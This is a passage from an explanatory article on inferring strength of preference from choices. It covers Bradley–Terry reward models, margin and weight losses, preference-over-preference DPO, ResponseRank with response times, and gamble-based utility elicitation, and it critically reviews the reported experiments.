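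The other factor is connectivity, which roughly measures whether two sets of scores that differ on the options must also differ in their predictions for the pairs in the data. Suppose the flat-hunter compares a only with b, and c only with d. Raising the scores of both a and b by 5 doesn't change the predictions for either pair, so the data don't determine the gap between b and c, and connectivity is zero. Adding comparisons between b and c would fix this.

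Pukdee and colleagues tested the role of the margin by generating comparisons among 16 artificial items, first from the original scores and then from evenly spaced scores with the same order. Models trained on the evenly spaced version ranked the items more accurately, especially when comparisons were scarce. The accuracy measure counts only whether the order is right, and even spacing removes all the original information about strength. A reward model's accuracy at predicting winners therefore does not show whether its score differences are right.

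They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested all of them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average learned difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

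SHP beat the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller differences, which fits the claim that connectivity matters, but four datasets can't establish much more than that. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model more directly than agreement with people.

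### Consistent choices and strong preferences

All of these methods assume that people choose more consistently when they care more. Exceptions are easy to find in both directions. Suppose two flats are identical except that one costs a dollar less a month. Someone choosing between them will pick the cheaper one 20 times out of 20 but barely care which they get. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices alone would estimate an infinite difference in utility, even though a weak preference is enough to explain them when the difference in price is so easy to see. Ryan considers this a major limitation of models that infer strength from choice probabilities, because people rarely choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, however small the difference.

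Conversely, people may waver between options that are far apart in value because the options are hard to compare. Si gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in their monthly cost, their network of doctors and the services they cover. If someone picks the better plan only 60% of the time, the standard model implies that the two plans are worth almost the same to them, so they lose little by choosing the worse one. But if they waver because the plans are hard to compare, they may lose a lot with each mistake. For the person who picked a over c only 60% of the time, a could be clearly the best option and c clearly the worst, with those two unusually hard to compare.

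Separating difficulty from value is hard when the data come from many people. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes and only value mattered, the last figure should have been at least 84%. One explanation is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But the percentages could also be the same if people had different tastes and each chose with perfect consistency. For example, 58% of people could rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 3% could rank KitKat first and M&M's last, and the remaining 39% could rank Fruit Snacks first.

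Si finds that differences between people explain the snack data, and a second dataset on the similarity of images, better than comparison difficulty does. This weakens one kind of evidence for comparison difficulty, but it doesn't justify inferring strength from frequency. If everyone chooses consistently, 84% measures how many people prefer KitKat, not how strongly they prefer it. But according to Si, differences between people whose choices depend only on value could not produce 90%, 90% and 60%, so a pattern like that would be evidence that some pairs are harder to compare.

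The best test would have the same people answer the same questions many times, but researchers can rarely collect such data. In the datasets used to train reward models, most pairs of answers appear only once, so they don't show how often one answer would be chosen over the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ResponseRank* that standard training can learn strength only from the model's generalisation between comparisons, and they look for extra evidence in signals such as response times.

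A model generalises by treating similar pairs as repetitions of one another, so the strength it learns depends on which pairs it treats as similar. Suppose 20 different pairs each contain one polite answer and one blunt answer, and annotators choose the polite one 15 times. A model that represents only politeness will give it a value of log 3, or 1.1, as if one person had judged the same pair 20 times and split 15 to 5. But the annotators may have cared a great deal about politeness in 15 of the pairs, and just as much about bluntness in the other five, where the user had asked for a frank opinion. The choices within each group then all go the same way, and a model that distinguishes the two kinds of request will learn large differences in opposite directions.

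If no choice in the data appears to go against the ranking, the training procedure determines the fitted strengths. Suppose the flat-hunter compares each of the six pairs once and follows the ranking every time. Widening all the gaps between scores always raises the likelihood, so there is no best fit without some limit on the scores, commonly a penalty on the sum of their squares. With that penalty, the fitted utilities come out close to 10, 6.7, 3.3 and 0, whether the person's real utilities are 10, 7, 6 and 0 or 10, 9, 1 and 0.

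## Learning from judgments of which preference is stronger

Someone who always chooses c over d may still be unsure whether they prefer c to d more strongly than they prefer a to b. Asking which preference is stronger can therefore provide information about strength even when ordinary choices never vary. To use this information, we have to treat the answers as noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model treats choices.

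### Noisy answers about two gaps

Vision researchers have a method for this called maximum likelihood difference scaling, which Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang introduced in 2003. An observer looks at two pairs of images and reports which pair differs more. The model assumes that the observer compares the two perceived gaps but makes a random error each time. In terms of utilities, the observer reports that the gap between c and d is larger when

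[u(c) − u(d)] − [u(a) − u(b)] + error > 0

The errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every question. The researcher fixes the two ends of the scale, then looks for the intermediate values and the spread that make the recorded answers most probable.

Suppose the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0 answers this way, but with errors that follow the logistic curve used earlier for choices. The gap between c and d is 3 points larger than the gap between a and b, so they will report that it is larger 95% of the time. Twenty such questions should produce about one reversal, while twenty choices between c and d would almost never produce any. Measuring c's lead over d to within half a point took 1,622 choices between those two flats. It takes about 354 answers if half of them are choices between a and b and the other half are difference comparisons. Adding an intermediate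 flat gave the same saving, but here we don't need to find one. (Comparing four options may well be noisier than comparing two. If the errors are 1.4 times as large and we know that, the total hardly changes, because larger errors also produce more reversals to learn from.)

How consistently someone answers also reveals the third-order information that seemed impractical to ask for directly. The person whose utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 7, 6 and 0 orders all the gaps in the same way as the person whose utilities are 13, 8, 7 and 0. But the first person will be more consistent when comparing the c-d gap with the a-b gap than when comparing the a-b gap with the b-c gap, and the reverse will be true of the second person.

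The method has the same weakness with comparisons of gaps that Bradley–Terry has with comparisons of options. If the person always gives the same answer about which gap is larger, the answers only narrow the possible utilities to the small triangle, and any further precision comes from the assumed error curve. The model also assumes that gaps add up. Maloney and Yang proposed a test of that assumption, based on the concatenation condition.

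### Grades as margins and as weights

Developers of reward models have usually asked for grades instead. When Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023, annotators chose the better of two answers and also marked how much better it was, on four levels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta turned the grades into margins. If s is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, σ is the logistic function and m is the margin, the training loss for one comparison is

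−log σ(s − m)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin added, which makes training keep widening the difference for longer when the grade is higher. Chittepu and colleagues report that the margin helped Llama 2's helpfulness model pick the better answer, especially when the two answers were easy to tell apart. HelpSteer2-Preference, a later NVIDIA project, instead used the grade as a weight, with the loss −m log σ(s), and found that this worked better than the margin.

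The margin formula treats a strong preference as a larger gap between scores, while the weight formula treats it as more evidence. Suppose a person picks a over b 15 times out of 20 and gives the same grade every time. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of 1.1. A margin of 1 raises the gap to 1.8. A weight of 3 leaves it at 1.1, because counting every answer three times doesn't change the proportions. The weight matters only when different comparisons pull the same scores in different directions, and the fit then favors the stronger preferences. The better results with weights don't show that the resulting score differences measure strength better.

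Either way, the developer has to convert the grades into numbers. If they set the margins to 1, 2 and 3, they assume that the gap for the top grade is three times the gap for the bottom one, although the annotators only put the grades in order.

Robotics researchers have tried asking people directly for a number that represents how strong their preference is. In 2021, Nils Wilde and colleagues showed people two possible robot movements and asked them to use a slider to show how much they preferred one over the other. They found that robots learned people's preferences more effectively from the slider than from plain choices. A slider is a grading scale with many levels, so it records finer distinctions than a scale with few levels, but people have to use it even more consistently from one question to the next.

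A newer kind of reward model grades the answers instead of the comparisons. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, such as a 10% chance of a 1, 30% of a 2 and 60% of a 3. If that answer was preferred to one with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, it gets the strictly higher rating 69% of the time, and training raises this probability.

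Preferences alone don't determine how far apart this model should rate two answers. Moving some of the preferred answer's probability up by one rating never makes it less likely to win, so training pushes preferred answers towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, however slight the preference. To counter this, the developers label each answer good, normal or bad, and train the model to keep its ratings in the matching part of the scale. If there are nine ratings, three for each label, a good answer must be at least 4 ratings above a bad one, while two good answers can differ by at most 2. The labels therefore make some gaps larger than others, even across prompts, if "good" means the same thing for every prompt.

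Adding the labels changed the results only slightly. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the average over four benchmarks fell from 74.2% to 73.9%. A second average, which leaves out RewardBench because of contaminated data, rose from 68.5% to 68.9%. These benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better answer, so they wouldn't show any improvement in the distances.

### One preference as the margin for another

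Chittepu and colleagues set the margin without any numerical grade. Their label records which of two preferences is stronger, and the score difference for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. If s is the difference for the stronger preference and w the difference for the weaker one, the loss is

−log σ(s − w)

Difference scaling with a logistic error would give the same formula. In their version, though, the training procedure treats w as a fixed number when it adjusts the model. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by reducing w. With s at 2 and w at 1.5, for example, the loss is 0.47. Keeping s at 2 and reducing w to −3 would lower the loss to 0.007, but the model would then score the rejected answer in the weaker pair above the preferred one. The formula allows this because it doesn't require w to be positive. Blocking the gradient (the signal that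 tells the training procedure how to change the model) through w removes this shortcut.

They apply the idea to direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before this training. An answer's implied score is

β × log(probability under the model / probability under the copy)

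where β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. Because such scores have no upper limit, early versions of the loss fluctuated wildly and could blow up. Chittepu and colleagues therefore clip w to between 0 and 10, and calculate it from a slowly updated average of the model. When the model has the weaker pair the wrong way round, w is clipped to 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

Blocking the gradient also means that a preference directly changes the model only when it is the stronger of its pair. How the pairs are chosen therefore matters a great deal, and the researchers tried two schemes.

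With random sampling, they draw pairs of preferences and label which preference in each pair is stronger. They use twice as many pairs as preferences, so each preference appears in four pairs on average. A preference in the strongest tenth will be the stronger one in 3.8 of its pairs on average, and a preference in the weakest tenth in only 0.2. About a quarter of all preferences will never be the stronger one, so the model never trains on them directly.

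Iterative sampling matches every preference with two weaker ones, so weak preferences get as much training as strong ones. This would be expensive with real annotators, who would have to answer about 20 questions to find two weaker matches for a preference that is stronger than only a tenth of the others.

### What preference-over-preference training achieved

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and the UltraFeedback dataset. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model's implied score is higher for the preferred answer. The correlation is between the model's score differences and the dataset's. The win rate is based on another reward model, UltraRM, which compared each model's answers with those of plain DPO.

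| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation | Win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15% | 0.29 | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.18% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Margins from the dataset's scores | 71.85% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Weights from the dataset's scores | 72.05% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Preference over preference, iterative | 79.97% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Preference over preference, random | 71.09% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

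No scheme is best on every measure. Iterative sampling gives by far the highest accuracy but the lowest correlation, because the model gets more of the weak preferences right and more of the strong ones wrong. Random sampling doesn't improve accuracy, but it gives the highest correlation and win rate. Its win rate is only about one percentage point above that of margins from the scores, which is within the reported uncertainty. The lead is larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of written answers, at 14.2% against 12.4%. A correlation of 0.36 is also modest, since the learned differences account for only about 13% of the variation in the dataset's differences.

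Chittepu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why random sampling should do better on unfamiliar data. For linear reward functions, they prove an upper limit on the error rate that includes a term proportional to √(Σ 1/m²), where the sum is over the margins m in the training data. Small margins dominate this sum. With a hundred margins of 1, the square root is 10, and adding one margin of 0.05 raises it to 22.4. Iterative sampling includes more weak preferences, so its upper limit is higher. As they acknowledge, the result offers intuition but no guarantee for neural networks, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

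The iterative version's 80% accuracy is probably due to giving weak preferences more training, not to information about strength. Chittepu and colleagues reversed up to half of the strength labels at random. With half reversed, the labels contain no information about strength. The correlation fell, as expected, but the accuracy of the iterative version rose slightly.

Win rates fell as Chittepu and colleagues reversed more labels at random, which suggests that the labels contributed something there. But in another test, where close calls were more likely to be reversed than clear ones, the win rate for random sampling rose from 56% with the least noise to 59% with the most. At that highest level, two preferences whose score differences are 2 points apart keep their correct label only 53% of the time. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to noise, but it could equally mean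 that the labels matter less than the method's name suggests.

They also checked whether the method does better simply because it trains on twice as many records. They trained the other versions for two passes over the full dataset instead of one, which raised some win rates and lowered others, and none reached 62.4%. They did not run this check for a smaller experiment with 7,500 preferences, in which random sampling reached a 77% win rate, compared with 60% for margins from the scores. Random sampling used at least four labelled pairs for every preference to reach 77%. With one pair per preference, and so the same number of training records as the other methods, its win rate was 57%.

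In the results so far, the labels came from the dataset's scores. With 5,000 preferences and labels from GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy was 62.98%, compared with 62.84% for plain DPO and 64.02% for weights from the scores. All the methods did about equally well on RewardBench, but the win rate with GPT-4.1-mini's labels was still 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins from the scores. None of the experiments, including those in the appendices, used labels from people, so they don't show whether people can supply them reliably.

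### What response times can show

Asking which preference is stronger takes extra time, so some researchers look for signs of strength in answers that people give anyway. One such sign is how quickly people answer, since they tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference.

Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of the two options. The larger the difference in utility, the faster the evidence drifts towards the better option. Suppose the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0 follows this model, with thresholds set to give the same choice probabilities as before, and takes an average of 4 seconds to decide between b and c.

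| Preference | Gap | Probability of choosing the better flat | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 1 | 73.1% | 4.0 seconds |
| a over b | 3 | 95.3% | 2.6 seconds |
| c over d | 6 | 99.8% | 1.4 seconds |
| a over d | 10 | 99.995% | 0.9 seconds |

Choice probabilities hardly distinguish the last two gaps, but the average decision time falls by 40% between them. Times could therefore help most with large gaps, where choices are least informative. Setting strength equal to one divided by time, as Jansen and colleagues did, is risky. In the table, that rule would make a over b 1.5 times as strong as b over c, when it is actually three times as strong. The table also averages only decision time, while a real measurement includes the time spent reading the question and clicking on the answer.

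In *Time will tell*, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer ask what we can infer without choosing a particular model. They assume only that people answer faster when the difference they feel at that moment is larger. Suppose someone picks b over c in six out of ten choices, but always slowly, and picks c quickly in the other four. If a slow choice reflects a difference of 1 and a quick one a difference of 3, c is better on average, because 4 × 3 is more than 6 × 1. If a quick choice reflects a difference of only 1.2, b is better. We can't tell which is right from the times alone, although a Bradley–Terry model would rank b above c.

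We can infer that b is at least as good as c on average if, for every time limit, the person is at least as likely to have chosen b by then as to have chosen c. This is because, for any threshold, differences above it in favour of b are then at least as common as those in favour of c. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, this inference requires weaker assumptions about noise than inference from choices alone.

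Choices and response times still identify only which option is better. If we transform all the felt differences by any increasing function, and change the link between difference and response time to match, we get exactly the same choices and times. Assuming that faster answers mean stronger preferences therefore lets us rank a person's answers by strength, but not measure the sizes of the differences.

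### Ranking comparisons within groups

ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only that order. It sorts comparisons by a sign of strength, such as response speed, and trains a reward model to put its score differences in the same order. Because one annotator may be slower than another, it sorts comparisons only within groups whose times should be comparable, such as all the answers from one annotator.

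If the flat-hunter decides at the average speeds in the table, the three choices between neighbouring flats rank as c over d, a over b, b over c. ResponseRank then adds an artificial last item, the anchor, with a fixed strength of 0. It models the ranking as a series of choices, first of the strongest item, then of the strongest of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of an item is proportional to e raised to the power of its strength. For the utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0, the probability of this ranking is

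[e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + e¹ + 1)] × [e³ / (e³ + e¹ + 1)] × [e¹ / (e¹ + 1)] = 0.58

The probability is less than one in a million for the utilities 10, 9, 1 and 0, because under those utilities the choice of b over c should have been the fastest, but it was the slowest.

The anchor preserves the direction of each preference. If the model scores a rejected answer above the preferred one, the difference is negative and falls below the anchor, which raises the loss. The anchor also removes the shortcut that made Chittepu and colleagues block the gradient. In a group of two comparisons, shrinking the weaker difference can lower the loss, but only to a point. If the stronger difference is 2, the loss is lowest when the weaker one is about 1.06.

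When a group contains only one comparison, the ranking has two items, the comparison and the anchor. The probability of that ranking is eˢ / (eˢ + 1), where s is the score difference, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have some indication of strength with comparisons that don't. In larger groups, the probability that one comparison ranks above another is the logistic function of the difference between their strengths. So ResponseRank amounts to difference scaling combined with Bradley–Terry, using response times instead of direct answers about strength.

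### Measuring whether a model has learned distances

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show whether its score differences are right, so Kaufmann and colleagues propose another measure, the Pearson distance correlation. They take random pairs of items and correlate the true and learned gaps in utility, ignoring which item is better. The correlation is 1 if the learned utilities are a positive affine transformation of the true ones. They interpret 0 as meaning that the model has learned nothing about distances, and a value clearly above 0 as meaning that it has learned something non-trivial.

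That second claim needs some care. If a model learns only the ranking of the four flats and spaces them evenly, the correlation across the six pairs is 0.79 for the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0, and 0.74 for the person with 10, 9, 1 and 0. Yet the model has learned nothing about strength beyond the few comparisons of gaps that follow from the ranking. The measure is useful for comparing two methods, but the value from even spacing would be a better baseline than 0.

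A test of ResponseRank used simulated data, with 50 training comparisons in each trial and 100 trials per condition. Each item had 20 random attributes, which a random neural network turned into a utility. The comparisons fell into five groups, each with its own random factor that scaled all its response times.

| How the data arose | Distance correlation, choices only | Distance correlation, with times | Accuracy, choices only | Accuracy, with times |
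|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the results of Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data, or roughly 31 to 42 of the 50 comparisons. Some of the rise in the distance correlation may reflect better rankings, since accuracy also rose. The improvement was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, which is probably the most realistic of the three but has the noisiest response times.

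The groups were essential. When Kaufmann and colleagues put all the comparisons into a single ranking, accuracy was four to six percentage points lower than with choices alone. Shuffling the times lowered it by about nine points. A poor measure of preference strength therefore leads to lower accuracy than no measure at all.

The ResponseRank paper also tried estimating the utility difference directly from response time with a formula. On noiseless data, when the formula was exactly right and all groups worked at the same speed, this gave a distance correlation of 0.70, slightly better than the 0.66 from ResponseRank, which uses only the order of the times. When the groups worked at different speeds, the formula's correlation fell to 0.23, while ResponseRank's stayed at 0.67.

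### Results with real annotators

For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 pairs of answers. Four annotators from a pool of 227 judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of new questions.

| Sign of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
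| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own grade, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no better than a random order. They included the time annotators spent grading the answers on several qualities and writing a justification, as well as choosing. They mostly reflected the length of the text, with a typical correlation of 0.47 for a given annotator, and correlated only weakly with agreement, at −0.08. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times may work better when annotators only choose, which is plausible, but this dataset isn't enough to confirm it.

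The annotators' own grades are the closest these experiments come to people comparing strengths of preference. Using the grades raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). One reason the gain was small is that a third of the comparisons could not be paired with a differently graded comparison from the same annotator, so their grades had no effect.

Agreement helped most, and training with it matched Bradley–Terry training on all the pairs while using about 30% fewer. But measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair, so using 70% of the pairs requires 2.8 times as many judgments as judging every pair once. The extra judgments alone don't explain the improvement. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as target probabilities in ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

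It is also unclear whether agreement measures strength. The score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts any votes for the other answer, and divides by four. Four people who all slightly prefer an answer give it 0.5, and so do two people who clearly prefer it and two who have no preference. Agreement therefore partly measures how widespread a preference is, like the 84% in the snack example, which measured how many people preferred KitKat. That information may help a reward model for many users, but it doesn't measure how much any one of them cares.

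Kaufmann and colleagues also trained simulated robots and a simulated car. They used the exact difference in reward between two stretches of behaviour to indicate the strength of a preference, so the ordering by strength contained no errors unless they added some. Without added noise, ResponseRank achieved a higher average final reward than Bradley–Terry in three of the four tasks, but with only five runs per task, most differences were within the margin of error. In the swimming task, the average reward was 168 with ResponseRank and 21 with Bradley–Terry, but the standard deviation with ResponseRank was 145.

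### What each method assumes

The methods differ mainly in how they infer the size of a gap from a recorded answer and what must stay constant for that inference to work.

| Method | What it records | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Difference scaling | Which of two gaps is larger | Errors follow the same curve for every question |
| Margins from grades or sliders | A level or a position | Each level stands for the same gap, and the developer knows its size |
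| Weights from grades | A level | Stronger preferences should count for more when comparisons conflict |
| Preference over preference | Which of two preferences is stronger | People can compare gaps across prompts by one standard |
| ResponseRank with times | The order of times in a group | Within the group, faster means stronger |
| ResponseRank with agreement | The order of agreement scores | More agreement means a stronger preference |

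We can check how much a method relies on exact numbers by distorting them. If one annotator's response times all double, ResponseRank is unaffected as long as that annotator's answers form their own group. But if a developer changes the margins from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 9, the reward model trained on them would change even though no annotator has changed their mind. Methods that use only the order of the numbers are safer against such distortions.

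Using only the order of response times doesn't help if that order reflects something other than strength of preference. In MultiPref, sorting by time within each annotator and each range of text lengths removed the two most obvious distortions, but the remaining order was almost unrelated to agreement. A developer can check for this with little effort before training by asking a few annotators which of their preferences are stronger and comparing their answers with the order of their response times.

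## Measuring strength through gambles and money

Response times and agreement scores are only indirect signs of strength. Asking what someone would risk or pay to get a better option is more direct. The flat-hunter might give up the certainty of c for a good enough chance of a, or pay extra rent for a. Gambles and payments both produce numbers, but each method needs its own assumption before we can treat its numbers as strengths of preference.

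### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, an interviewer offers a choice between flat c for certain and a gamble that gives flat a with probability p and flat d otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. If a has a utility of 10 and d has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 10p, so a person who is indifferent at 60% gives c a utility of 6. If the same person is indifferent at 70% when b is the sure option, b has a utility of 7.

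Those two answers determine the whole scale, which even all fifteen comparisons of gaps could not do. Gambles can also have utilities that no flat on a short list has. For example, a 60% chance of a, with d otherwise, has a utility of 6.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed expected utility theory in the eighteenth century (Moscati and Zappia, 2024, *Between Worlds*). In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) lists four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity implies that if someone prefers a to c and c to d, there is a probability p for which a gamble that gives a with probability p, and d otherwise, is exactly as good as c. Without continuity, the interviewer might never find the right p. Independence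 requires that someone who prefers a to b also prefers a 30% chance of a to a 30% chance of b, as long as the other 70% gives the same result in both gambles. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, and their utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

### Choosing the gambles and allowing for errors

The interviewer can narrow down p through a series of yes-or-no choices instead of asking for it outright. Chen, Liu and Xu developed a method for choosing those questions when the outcomes are sums of money. It tracks which utility functions are consistent with the answers so far and finds the sum whose utility is still most uncertain. The interviewer then offers a choice between that sum for certain and a gamble, with the probability set so that the answer halves the remaining range for that utility.

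A simplified version for the flats takes four questions to get close.

| Sure option | Chance of a in the gamble | Choice | Range left for b | Range left for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 50% | c | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| b | 75% | gamble | 5 to 7.5 | 5 to 7.5 |
| c | 62.5% | gamble | 5 to 7.5 | 5 to 6.25 |
| b | 62.5% | b | 6.25 to 7.5 | 5 to 6.25 |

The possible utilities now fill an area of 1.56, against 6.25 after every comparison of gaps, and further questions would keep shrinking it. An older method picks the sure sum at random, and Chen and colleagues know of no proof that it narrows the possibilities to one utility function. They prove that their own method does so under fairly mild conditions. In their simulations, it also narrowed the range faster than the random method and a version of the polyhedral method.

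That proof assumes people answer without error. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people choosing between gambles are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. If 80% of repeated choices agree, and every answer is equally likely to be a mistake, about 11% of answers are mistakes. The chance that all four answers in the table are right is then only 62%, and a single mistake permanently excludes the true utilities.

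Chen and Liu therefore add a random error to the expected utility of each option. With the error distribution they assume, this gives the Bradley–Terry model, with gambles among the options. The probability of choosing c over a gamble with a chance p of a is

1 / (1 + e^−[u(c) − 10p]/σ)

where σ is the size of the errors. They estimate the utilities and σ together, and require the utility of money to rise with the amount but at a falling rate. Their tests use a simulated decision-maker.

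In an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, the unit depends on how attentive the person is, but gambles remove that dependence. Suppose that three times out of four the flat-hunter chooses c over a 50% chance of a, but only one time out of four chooses c over a 70% chance of a. The even point, where either choice is equally likely, is then a 60% chance of a, so c is at 6 and σ is 0.91. With more attention σ would fall, but c would stay at 6. The even point doesn't depend on the logistic curve either, provided that errors are equally likely to favour either option.

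### One scale or two

Earlier we treated a choice of c over a coin toss between a and d as equivalent to the statement that c over d beats a over c. That equivalence has a premise. Let u be the utilities that predict a person's choices between gambles, and let v be the scale whose differences represent their strengths of preference. As before, the person chooses c over the toss exactly when

u(c) − u(d) > u(a) − u(c).

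The statement about strength is v(c) − v(d) > v(a) − v(c). The two are guaranteed to agree for all options only if u is a positive affine transformation of v, meaning that the same scale represents both choices under risk and strength of preference.

Suppose another flat-hunter puts c at 4 on the strength scale, so they prefer a to c more strongly than c to d. They also dislike risk, and their utilities for gambles are u = 10 × √(v/10). This gives c a utility of 6.3, so they choose it over the toss. An observer who assumed that strengths and gambles share a single scale would wrongly conclude that they prefer c to d more strongly than a to c.

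The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions allow for this person because they concern only choices between gambles. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that the older economists' utility and the new kind were both measurable, but by different procedures, so they need not agree. *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (Wakker, 1994) traces how this view became dominant. In 1957 a standard textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed the belief that utilities from gambles represent strength of preference as a fallacy. Even von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they spoke of utility differences "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion".

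Some analysts responded by measuring both scales. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, argue that the usual measures of risk attitude mix up how strongly people feel about the outcomes with how they feel about taking risks. The 1982 version of *Relative Risk Aversion* defines a separate measure of risk attitude by comparing the two scales. The second flat-hunter would count as risk-averse on this measure because u rises more and more slowly as v rises. Someone whose u equals v would count as risk-neutral, even if each further dollar added less utility than the last.

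Wakker argues for a single utility scale mainly by analogy with mass. Mass became central to physics once physicists found that different ways of measuring it gave the same result, and he thinks utility needs the same status to be useful in the social sciences. A scale that only predicts choices between gambles from other such choices can't help with setting tax rates or judging welfare. This is a good reason to hope for a single scale, but it isn't evidence that people have one.

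His objections to the two-scale approach are more specific. The measured scales might differ because of errors, the way the interviewer asks, or distorted probabilities. The approach also relies on expected utility theory, so it fails where that theory fails. Finally, he doubts that anyone can observe v. This last objection is weaker if we accept people's answers to difference comparisons as data. An analyst can then ask about both the toss and the strengths and check whether the answers match. A mismatch would not settle the dispute until the analyst had ruled out distorted probabilities.

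### When people distort probabilities

Many people take 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice only divides both chances by four, so under expected utility theory a person who prefers the 3,000 option in the first choice should also prefer it in the second, whatever their utilities. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* describes how Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained such patterns in 1979 by proposing that people replace each probability with a decision weight that isn't proportional to it.

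A simple version of this idea gives absurd results. Suppose people treat every 1% chance as if it were 3%. A lottery with a hundred equally likely prizes, all slightly under $100, would then seem worth nearly $300 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount. Rank-dependent utility, the theory Wakker favours, avoids this by weighting the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better. For a gamble between a and d, the value is

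w(p) × u(a) + [1 − w(p)] × u(d)

where w(p) is the weight for probability p. Attitudes to risk can now show up in w, which leaves u free to represent strength. Wakker admits that the weights change too abruptly when two outcomes swap ranks, and that in 1994 the theory had no very convincing empirical support.

Distorted weights bias the standard gamble. Suppose the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0 treats a 70% chance as if it were 60%. They will find c as good as the gamble when p is 70%, so the interviewer will put c at 7 instead of 6. Better statistics won't remove this bias. The two 2026 methods both assume expected utility, so with enough questions they would converge on the wrong number.

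### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) describes a way to make the weights cancel. In one experiment, participants imagined investing in a foreign country where either of two candidates might win an election. The amounts are in thousands of marks.

| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
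| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | Y |

Participants named the Y that made the two investments equally good. That amount then replaced the 100, they named a new Y, and the process repeated. For the 13 finance researchers in the analysis, the successive amounts averaged 215, 345, 503 and 709.

If a participant's first answer is 215, the gain from 100 to 215 under candidate 2 exactly makes up for the loss from 80 to 10 under candidate 1. If their next answer is 345, the gain from 215 to 345 makes up for the same loss. Writing q for the weight on a win by candidate 2,

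q × [u(215) − u(100)] = (1 − q) × [u(80) − u(10)]

q × [u(345) − u(215)] = (1 − q) × [u(80) − u(10)]

The right sides are the same, so the two gains in utility are equal whatever q is. The method therefore works without anyone knowing the probability of either result, even if the interviewer describes one result only as "probable". The participant may also distort the probabilities by any amount, provided that they do so in the same way each time. Under rank-dependent utility they do, because a win by candidate 2 brings the better outcome in every question.

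The answers form a ruler of equal steps in utility, like the one in the uniqueness theorem, except that choices between gambles set the steps. The average steps widen from 115 to 130, 158 and then 206, so each extra thousand marks adds less utility than the last. However, the method uses more complicated gambles and usually needs a few more of them. Each answer also feeds into the next question, so a careless answer affects the rest of the ruler.

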